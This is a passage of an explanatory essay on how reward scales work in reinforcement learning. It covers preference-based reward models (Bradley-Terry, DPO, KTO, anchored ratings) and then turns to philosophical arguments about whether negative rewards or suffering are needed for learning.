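The agent divides by 1,000 if the returns span a range of 1,000, but only by 1 if they span 0.01 because it has found almost no reward yet, so small differences stay small. Batch normalization would enlarge them a hundredfold or more. Using percentiles also keeps a few extreme returns from inflating the divisor, but those returns can then produce very large advantages. If 2% of the returns are 1,000 and the rest are 0, both percentiles are 0, the divisor is 1, and the rare successes get advantages of almost 1,000.

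The normalization also allows DreamerV3 to use one entropy coefficient, 0.0003, for all its tasks. When the range of returns is above 1, the division keeps reward and entropy in roughly the same proportion. When the range is below 1, the reward scale acts as an inverse temperature again. For example, in a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 0.001, the agent chooses the better one 97% of the time, but only 58% of the time if every reward is ten times smaller.

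## Rewards learned from human preferences

In most of the tasks so far, a designer or a checking program set the rewards, so the rewards had a zero even if the learner later removed it. Rules that score helpful answers or good backflips are hard to write, so developers can instead show people pairs of answers or video clips and ask which is better. They train a *reward model*, a network whose scores predict those choices, and use the scores as rewards. Choices between pairs contain information only about differences, so the scores have no zero until someone picks one.

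### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a strength above zero, and the chance that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes each strength as e^r, where r is the score. The formula then becomes

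$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

If the scores are equal, people should choose A half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, they should choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

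### A separate constant for each prompt

For a language model, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Any amount added to both scores cancels:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Prompt 2, after subtracting 10 | −7 | −9 | 88% |

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, write the shifted reward as r(x, y) + C(x), where x is the prompt, y is the answer and C is any function of the prompt. The data therefore can't show whether an answer is good in itself or better than an answer to another prompt.

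A trained network computes all its scores with the same weights, so it won't add a very different constant to each prompt, but nothing in the data corrects the constants it does add. Comparisons between answers to different prompts could fix these constants relative to one another, leaving only one undetermined constant for the whole dataset. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that such comparisons can improve reward models, although it is hard to say what someone means by preferring a recipe to a proof.

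The constants are harmless in many of the training methods described earlier. GRPO and RLOO subtract an average over answers to the same prompt, which removes C(x). The best policy under a KL penalty also depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. PPO's critic, however, has to learn C(x) for each prompt.

### Where the unit comes from

The preference data do determine the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every score would turn a prediction of 73% into 88%, which would no longer match how often people choose that answer. The scale of the gaps depends on an assumption about noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley-Terry model amounts to assuming that a person adds a random error to each score and picks the higher total, with errors drawn from one fixed distribution. If labelers took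 more care and their errors halved, the reward model would learn a gap twice as large for the same two answers.

The unit of reward depends on how much noise we assume in people's answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. If people prefer one clip 90% of the time, the plain formula gives a reward gap of 2.2, but this assumption raises it to 2.8.

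Perfect labelers would reveal less, because they would choose the better answer every time whether the gap in reward was 1 or 100. Their choices would show only the order of the answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the order isn't always enough to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance, as in the earlier choice between a certain 10 and a gamble.

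John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used choices between gambles to measure gaps in utility without relying on noise in people's choices, and published the proof in 1947. Suppose someone finds getting B for sure exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. On that person's utility scale, B then lies 70% of the way from C to A. If all the person's choices are consistent in certain ways, they determine the relative sizes of all the gaps, but not a zero or a unit, so C and A could be 0 and 1 or −50 and 200. Bradley-Terry scores also have no natural zero, but the noise gives them a unit.

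Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data would reveal about a reward function if there were an unlimited amount of it:

| Data | Zero | Relative sizes of gaps | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length, including empty ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perfect comparisons of clips of any length, including empty ones | Yes | Depends on the task | No |
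| Perfect choices between gambles over complete runs | No | Yes | No |

An empty clip has a return of exactly zero, so it gives the reward scale a zero point. If people prefer a single step to an empty clip 73% of the time, the step must be worth +1. But it isn't clear how anyone would choose between a step and an empty clip. Skalse and colleagues also stress that the results for noisy comparisons depend on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

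They found that most kinds of data contain enough information to find the best policy in the same task. Perfect comparisons are an exception because they don't always show how much better one option is than another.

### Choosing a zero by convention

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between clips one to two seconds long. They shifted the learned rewards to a mean of zero, noting that the data left the position of the rewards "underdetermined". They also rescaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. The Atari value let them keep the learning rate and entropy bonus they used with the real rewards. They averaged several reward models, normalizing each one first so that its arbitrary level and scale would not affect the average.

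In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues used a more meaningful reference for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following language model. They added a constant to the reward model's output so that answers written by human labelers scored zero on average. But a single constant can't correct offsets that differ between prompts, so a positive score doesn't show that an answer is better than one a person would write for the same prompt.

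*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) ranks a fixed set of items and requires their scores to sum to zero. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) instead adds a small training penalty proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls scores of 3 and 1 toward 1 and −1. This fixes the additive constant for each prompt, but it places zero at the midpoint between the two answers people compared, so two excellent answers can get the same scores as two terrible ones.

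### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It works because the constant for each prompt cancels. The last section gave a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with price β. Solved for the reward, it becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

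Nobody can compute the normalizing sum Z(x) for a language model, because it runs over every possible answer. But it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears from the difference between two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right)$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy so that the preference probabilities it implies fit people's choices. Adding C(x) to every reward for a prompt x would raise the normalizing term, β log Z(x), by C(x) and leave the policy unchanged.

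Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy gives answer A with probability 2% and answer B with probability 4%. If training changes these to 4% and 3%, the formula predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time. It makes the same prediction if training changes them to 1% and 0.75%, even though A, the preferred answer, is then half as likely as under the reference policy. The formula therefore allows both answers to become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

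### Clips of equal length and early endings

In robotics and games, people watch and compare clips, and a reward model scores each step. If both clips have three steps, adding c to every step adds 3c to both totals, so the difference between them stays the same. In the earlier gridworld, a reward of +1 per step fits comparisons of equal-length clips as well as the correct −1 does, but it should lead the learner to avoid the goal. *Models of human preference* reports that rewards learned this way performed catastrophically in gridworlds with episodes unless the researchers added a workaround.

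Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. When a robot fell, its episode continued, and the robot received a penalty that the reward model had to learn from people's choices. The Atari games still restarted, but the agent was not told when an episode ended, so it treated play as one endless episode. The researchers said they did this because endings reveal information about the task. A robot whose episode ends when it falls might learn to stay upright without any human feedback, as the Hopper robot did with an untrained discriminator. Removing the endings also made it harmless to add a constant to the reward at every step.

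*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests another remedy: letting a clip continue past the end of an episode with zero-reward steps. Suppose one clip reaches the goal on its first step and the other walks for three steps without reaching it. With −1 per step, the totals are −1 and −3, and people should prefer the first clip 88% of the time. With +1 per step, the totals are 1 and 3, and they should prefer it 12% of the time. A learner can therefore distinguish the two rewards from people's choices. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also added pairs of clips that help identify the unknown constant, and found that the learned rewards led to near-optimal behavior more often.

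*Models of human preference* proposes that people judge a clip by its *regret*, the amount by which its actions reduce the best return still achievable, rather than by its total reward. The paper compares a clip of a car speeding toward a wall it has not yet hit with one of a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second. On 1,812 choices by 50 people, the average prediction error was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with total reward, while guessing would give 0.69. Regret also has a natural zero, which is the regret of the best available action. If adding a constant to the reward at each step changes which actions are best, it also changes the regrets, so the data can reveal the constant.

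*Learning Optimal Advantage* examines the case where people judge by regret but the reward model is trained as if they judge by total reward. The model then learns an approximation of each action's advantage under the best policy, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. If the learned values are exact, using them as the reward gives the same best policies as the true reward. Small errors make the sign important, because an undiscounted learner does best to repeat a loop of actions forever if its total reward is positive, and to finish if every loop has a negative total.

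The researchers checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds. They compared a learner that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that chose the highest number in each state, a choice that adding a constant to every number can't change. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop, together with whether the task called for finishing, correctly predicted which learner would do better.

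### Thresholds and combined scores

A company might show users only answers that score above 2. In the earlier table, answer A to prompt 2 passes with a score of 3 but fails after the subtraction, although the reward model fits people's choices equally well before and after. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score is not the probability that an answer is correct. Uses such as safety filters need a further calibration step to convert scores into probabilities, but picking the highest-scoring of several answers to one prompt does not.

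Combining several reward models can also require a zero. Adding their scores is safe, because the constants add up to another constant for the prompt. But a cautious designer might use the lowest score that any of the models gives:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lower score | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2, after adding 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Lower score after the addition | 1 | 2 |

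The winner changes from A to B, although model 2's predictions stay the same. *Helping or Herding?* adds a penalty on the sum of scores to prevent this.

Wang and colleagues choose a reference answer for each prompt and transform the score into

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\left(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\right)$$

This is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the answer to the reference. C(x) cancels inside the parentheses. For harmlessness, their reference was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the model before this training and used the 85th percentile of the scores as the reference.

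The transformation shrinks score differences between answers that are already much better than the reference. Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and a KL coefficient of 1, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by about 10. With transformed scores, it multiplies it by only 1.01.

The transformation also changes how two goals combine. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a second beats it 45% of the time on one goal and 99% on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total. If the judgments are independent, the first answer has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both goals and the second about 45%, so the first has the higher total after the transformation. In experiments that trained a language model for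 both goals, training on the transformed scores did better than training on the raw ones at every strength of KL penalty, as judged by a separate model.

### Kahneman-Tversky optimization

Some datasets label single answers as desirable or undesirable, without pairs. The constant then doesn't cancel, so the learner needs a reference point. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) in *KTO* (2024). The method takes the idea of a reference point from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth.

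KTO uses the logarithm of an answer's current probability divided by its reference probability as the reward r, as DPO does apart from the factor β. It then maximizes the average of

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the answer is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The weights λ_D and λ_U let the designer compensate for having many more examples of one kind than the other. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy. This divergence is the average of r over the policy's own answers, so z₀ works much like a baseline.

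If β and both weights are 1 and the reference point z₀ has reached 2, the learner treats a desirable answer with r = 2 as average and keeps raising its probability at the full rate. If z₀ were fixed at 0, the same answer would count as a clear gain, and the update would be only 42% as large.

Implementations estimate z₀ by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, as *SLIME* (2026) describes. This takes little compute but gives a rough estimate. Adaptations of KTO differ over whether prompts share a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which applies KTO to image generation, averages the divergence over all prompts. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a separate reference point for each prompt.

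Removing the reference point z₀ lowered KTO's scores by 3.6 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 4.0 on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. Replacing the S-shaped value function with the logarithmic curve that DPO uses lowered them by 9.4 and 11.0 points. The reference point helps, but the shape of the value function seems to matter more.

### Anchored reward models

The most direct way to give a reward model's scores a meaningful zero is to ask people to judge each answer on its own. Wang and colleagues point out that if a reward model learns from labels of "good" and "bad" on single answers, its score is the log-odds that an answer is good, so a score of zero means a 50% chance of a "good" label. Some recent work adds a smaller number of these labels to ordinary comparisons.

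Fang and colleagues train a model that predicts the average quality of an answer and the standard deviation of opinions about it. Comparisons alone don't determine the zero or the unit of this scale, because the predicted comparisons stay the same if every average shifts by the same amount or if all averages and standard deviations are multiplied by the same factor. To fix both, they add labels showing whether an answer exceeds a low threshold and a high one. For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and an answer exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 16%. On a bell curve, the low threshold is then one standard deviation below the average and the high threshold is one above it, so the average and the standard deviation are both 1.

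They report better results than other reward models on four datasets in which people often disagree. Those datasets had no labels of this kind, so they made the labels from scores given by another reward model or by a language model acting as a judge. They subtracted the average score and placed the thresholds at a low and a high percentile. Zero therefore corresponds to the average score that this other model gave the training answers. If that model also learned only from comparisons, its arbitrary constants for each prompt carry over into the labels.

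*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) uses human ratings to set the zero of its reward scale. Experts compared paintings, with ties allowed, and also rated some of them from 1 to 5. The comparisons can't set the zero, because the probability of each outcome, including a tie, depends only on the difference between the two paintings' scores. The method therefore gives each rated painting a target score, which is its median rating minus 3, and penalizes scores that are far from the target. A median rating of 4 gives a target of +1, and a median of 2 gives −1. The penalty has a small weight, so the comparisons can still move a painting's score away from its target, but only the ratings determine the overall level of the scores.

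## Do these invariances show that negative reward is dispensable?

Scores learned from preferences have no zero until someone picks one, and many of the learners described so far discard whatever zero the designer chose. That suggests an argument against negative reward:

1. The best behavior depends on the differences between rewards, not on their level.
2. Learners that work well already subtract the level before they update.
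3. So a designer could make every reward positive, and the learner would be just as capable.

The first step holds for tasks whose length the learner can't affect. The second holds for most policy-gradient methods, although a critic usually still has to learn the overall level of reward. The conclusion matters outside engineering only if reward has something to do with feeling.

### Pearce's gradients of well-being

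David Pearce makes a similar claim about living creatures. In his talk *The Abolitionist Project* (HedWeb, 2007), he predicts that our descendants will live on gradients of genetically programmed well-being. Pearce (2026) argues that something that doesn't feel bad could serve every cognitive and motivational function of suffering. Pain makes an animal withdraw a damaged limb, but in his view any distinctive and reliably motivating signal could do that.

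He would keep the differences. HedWeb (2026) compares the life he has in mind to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasurable throughout. If bliss were perfectly uniform, feelings could no longer serve as signals, and he suggests that unfeeling AI might then have to take over that role. This matches the mathematics, since a learner that gets the same reward for everything has nothing to learn from.

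Pearce doesn't extend the claim to computers. In the interview with Raal, he said that no classical digital computer can solve the binding problem, or how separate processes combine into one unified experience. The reward-shift results are therefore at most an analogy for his proposal.

### Reward shifts and measures of happiness

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, applies the shift result to welfare. His example is a program that balances a pole on a cart and receives a reward of 0 until the pole falls and −1 when it does. If the program has a fixed lifespan, adding a large enough constant makes every reward positive without changing the best actions. Tomasik finds it absurd that this could turn suffering into happiness, since a computer stores negative numbers, like positive ones, as strings of zeros and ones.

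The fixed lifespan matters even in this example. If a trial ends when the pole falls, raising every reward still favors balancing. But with γ = 0.99, lowering every reward by more than about 0.01 makes it best to drop the pole at once. Tomasik considers using this to locate a real zero, at the point where an agent would rather stop than go on. He doubts that this fully explains the difference between pain and pleasure, because he would still feel them as different if he knew when he was going to die.

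His result also weakens his recommendation to replace punishments with rewards to treat such programs more humanely. He himself warns that the sign of the reward may not be enough to separate good experiences from bad ones. If the replacement only shifts every reward by the same amount, it is hard to see what it improves.

In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) require a measure of happiness to be invariant to adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number. They treat reward as the counterpart of pleasure and define happiness as the temporal-difference error, leaving aside whether the agent experiences anything. In one example, an airline passenger gets a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a positive reward, but her expected future has become so much worse that the error is negative.

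Their measure only partly meets the requirement. Multiplying the rewards also multiplies the error, so only the error's sign stays the same. After an upward shift in the rewards, the errors are too high until the agent's estimates catch up, so even the sign may change at first.

After that, the higher rewards make no difference. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent with correct values for its own policy has an average error of zero, however large its rewards are. If its values are instead correct for the best policy, but it sometimes acts differently, the average is zero or below. In the earlier choice between A, with a reward of 10, and B, with a reward of 11, such an agent has an error of −1 after A and 0 after B. The errors are the same if the rewards are −11 for A and −10 for B.

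On this definition, making all rewards positive would not make a learner happier for long. There is little evidence for the definition, however. Daswani and Leike compared it with the moods people reported while playing a gambling game on their phones. The average correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.59 for a model that equates happiness with total reward. Because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, the two models made similar predictions, and Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive.

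### Agents with an aspiration level

One set of experiments seems to show that negative rewards are useful. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, put Q-learning agents in a grid of 49 squares, where food was worth +1, poison −1 and every other square 0. The agents learned from a *subjective reward* instead of these numbers:

$$f = w_1\,r + w_2\,(r - Q(s,a)) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

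Here r is the original reward, Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate for the action, and ρ is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The researchers searched for the weights and the aspiration level that earned the most original reward. The best agents of each kind earned:

| Task | Original reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
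| The agent can stay on the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Each meal sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| The food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helped because it made the agents explore. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square gives a negative subjective reward, so its estimated value falls below zero, the estimate for unvisited squares, and the agent moves on. With an aspiration level of −0.1, every empty square gives a small positive subjective reward, so the agent will probably never find the food.

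A level that was too high also did harm. In a larger grid, where each meal sent the agent back to the start, the comparing agent gave the starting squares such low values that it began to avoid the food. If subjective reward stands for momentary happiness, as Dubey and colleagues assume for illustration, the most successful agents were moderately unhappy.

However, comparing rewards with a fixed aspiration level only shifts them by −ρ and then rescales them by a positive factor. As the section on initial estimates explained, a table-based Q-learner would make the same choices with the original rewards if its estimates started higher by ρ/(1 − γ). For ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, this means starting at 90. That agent would explore just as well, and its only negative rewards would come from the poison. (The results also held in grids without poison.) So the experiment shows that rewards below the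 agent's initial expectations help it explore, but not that they have to be below zero.

The expectation term, by contrast, changes the task. Putting all the weight on that term is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂), apart from the reward scale and the step size. With w₂ = 1, the discount factor falls from 0.99 to about 0.5. The estimates then stay small, which helps the agent abandon a square when the food has moved.

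Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, cite simulations in which agents did better with alternating positive and negative affect than with positive affect alone. Their description doesn't make clear whether the agents needed negative affect or only more contrast. They also cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who holds that suffering is necessary for autonomous self-motivation. Agarwal and Edelman argue that a useful conscious machine has to be sensitive to good and bad experiences, so that it prefers reaching its goals to failing. But a preference requires only that one experience be better than the other. Their main proposal is to keep negative affect but change what the machine identifies with, so that it doesn't experience the negative states as its own.

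### Schubert's injured robot

Reducing Suffering quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who asks how to build a robot that responds sensibly to injury but learns only from positive reinforcement. If the robot gets pleasure from looking after an injured leg, it will try to get injured. If it gets pleasure from narrowly avoiding injury, it will look for danger. If it is happier the safer it feels, it may neglect an accidental injury. The remaining option is to shift the whole reward scale upward.

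Some made-up numbers show why the shift behaves differently from a reward for care:

| | Unhurt | Hurt and caring for the leg | Hurt and ignoring the leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Reward for care instead of punishment for injury | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Original rewards plus 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The reward for care fails because it makes being hurt better than being unhurt. The shift makes all the robot's rewards positive but keeps every difference between them, so the robot still avoids injury and looks after its leg when it is hurt.

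Schubert objects that shifting the rewards doesn't change the robot's behavior. When injured, it would still call for help as if it were suffering, so it seems that the pain would still be there. Brian Tomasik reaches the same conclusion from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in the system. If two systems process information and behave in the same way, a functionalist has to say that they feel the same, so shifting the numbers would not remove any pain.

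That conclusion is strictly valid only when the shift leaves the processing unchanged. Centering the rewards and adjusting the starting estimate to match nearly meets this condition, since the learner makes the same choices throughout. But if the designer raises the rewards and changes nothing else, the learner may explore less or learn more slowly. A functionalist could then say that the learner's states differ from what they were before the shift, though it isn't obvious why exploring less would mean the learner is no longer in pain.

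Pearce has to disagree with this kind of functionalism at some point. HedWeb distinguishes dissatisfaction from a "functional analogue" that might replace it in future people. If the analogue does everything dissatisfaction does, it can feel different only if function doesn't determine feeling. If it does less, removing the suffering also changes how the creature works, and someone has to show that the creature can manage without the missing function.

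Tomasik thinks much improvement of the second kind is possible. A teacher can get students through a math test by entertaining them or by threatening to fail them, and people with very different baseline moods can do the same jobs. He thinks a civilization could greatly reduce suffering but probably not eliminate it, because some systems will always need to respond to bad news much as animals in pain do.

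He also speculates that pleasure might mean that things are good enough, and pain that something has to change. A simple reward maximizer has no such dividing line because it always prefers more reward. But even an agent with a threshold doesn't need negative rewards, because its threshold could be 10 instead of zero. It would then keep going when its reward is above 10 and change course when it is below 10.

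### Learners that see little of the world

The best policy may also be the wrong thing to compare, because two learners with the same best policy could end up with quite different habits. A learner in a large world experiences only a tiny part of it and has to generalize to the rest, so it can't try every action repeatedly to find the best one. If all its learning signals are positive, early experiences strengthen whatever habits happened to produce them, and some methods can lock in a bad action permanently.

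One reply is that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average policy-gradient update and only adds noise. A modest shift would then affect how fast the learner converges but not the policy it converges to. The convergence proofs described earlier support this for plain policy gradients in simple choice problems.

But a designer who wants only positive rewards sometimes needs a large shift, because the constant has to exceed the worst possible penalty. If a robot loses 1 point for an ordinary mistake and 1,000 for falling down the stairs, every reward has to rise by more than 1,000. Without a baseline, a shift that large makes the updates extremely noisy. With a critic, the learner first has to learn the new reward level, and in the Humanoid experiments a large shift badly hurt PPO unless it also used reward centering.

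The reply is convincing for small shifts and simple tasks. With neural networks and large shifts, the designer may need to subtract the level again, which would make the learner's signals negative about as often as before.

### Why a zero may save energy

In 1995, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng asked why animals evolved both pleasure and pain if positive rewards could do the same job, with starving just less enjoyable than eating. He answered that enjoyment and suffering both take energy, and that each additional unit probably takes more than the last. Suppose an animal needs a difference of 10 between eating and starving, and the energy a feeling takes is the square of its size. Feelings of +10 and 0 then use 100 units of energy in total, while +5 and −5 use 50.

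A small model shows where the zero should go. A trainer sends a robot a signal after each day's work, and the robot is equally likely to score 10, 11 or 13. The signals have to preserve the differences between the scores, but the trainer can choose which score counts as zero:

| Score that counts as zero | Signals | Total cost if each costs its size | Total cost if each costs its square |
|---|---|---|---|
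| 0 | 10, 11, 13 | 34 | 390 |
| 10 | 0, 1, 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 11, the median | −1, 0, +2 | 3 | 5 |
| 11.33, the mean | −1.33, −0.33, +1.67 | 3.33 | 4.67 |

If the trainer wants to minimize the total size of the signals, the best zero is the median reward. If the trainer wants to minimize the sum of their squares, the best zero is the mean, and the signals then average zero, as centered rewards do. But the trainer could avoid negative signals altogether by putting the zero at 10, which raises the total size from 3 to 4 and the sum of squares from 4.67 to 10. The model gives a reason to use negative signals but doesn't show that the robot needs them.

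Nerve cells can't fire at a negative rate, so a single group that represented both pleasure and pain would have to fire fairly fast in ordinary moments to leave room to slow down. In Reducing Suffering, Tomasik speculates that two separate systems use less energy, since both can stay nearly quiet when nothing important is happening. If he is right, the division between pleasure and pain is partly an accident of biology. A computer has no such reason to keep its rewards near zero, because a 64-bit number takes up the same space whatever its value.

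### Negative rewards and negative learning signals

The conclusion of the argument at the start of this section could mean either that no *reward* needs to be negative or that no *learning signal* does. The learning signal is an advantage or a temporal-difference error, which the learner computes from its rewards.

The results on centering support the claim about rewards if several conditions hold:

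- The rewards have a lower limit, so that some constant makes all of them positive.
- The constant doesn't make longer episodes more attractive than shorter ones.
- The initial value estimates rise by the same amount as the true values, or the learner removes the constant from its first update on.
- No clipping or squashing changes the differences between rewards before the learner uses them.

A table-based Q-learner that meets these conditions can go through exactly the same sequence of policies with positive rewards as with negative ones. With a neural network, the match may be only approximate.

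The same results contradict the claim about learning signals. Even if a designer makes every reward positive, some advantages will be negative unless all the actions are equally good, as the section on baselines showed.

A learner that estimates values can't easily do without negative errors, because only they can lower an estimate that is too high. If the food in Dubey and colleagues' grid moves, an agent that could only raise its estimates would keep going back to the square where it used to be. If rewards are random, even a perfect estimate produces both positive and negative errors.

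A policy-gradient learner without a baseline receives only positive signals when all rewards are positive, and in simple problems it can still find the best action. Even then, making one action more likely makes the others less likely.

The mathematics doesn't determine which of these numbers, if any, corresponds to a feeling. Daswani and Leike chose the temporal-difference error, which a reward shift can't permanently change. Reducing Suffering rejects the idea that happiness is just an improvement on what came before, since a person who stayed in a single state of enjoyment would still be happy. Once a monkey has learned that a tone predicts juice, its dopamine cells respond to the tone, much as a temporal-difference error would. Judging by our own experience, though, the pleasure comes from drinking the juice.
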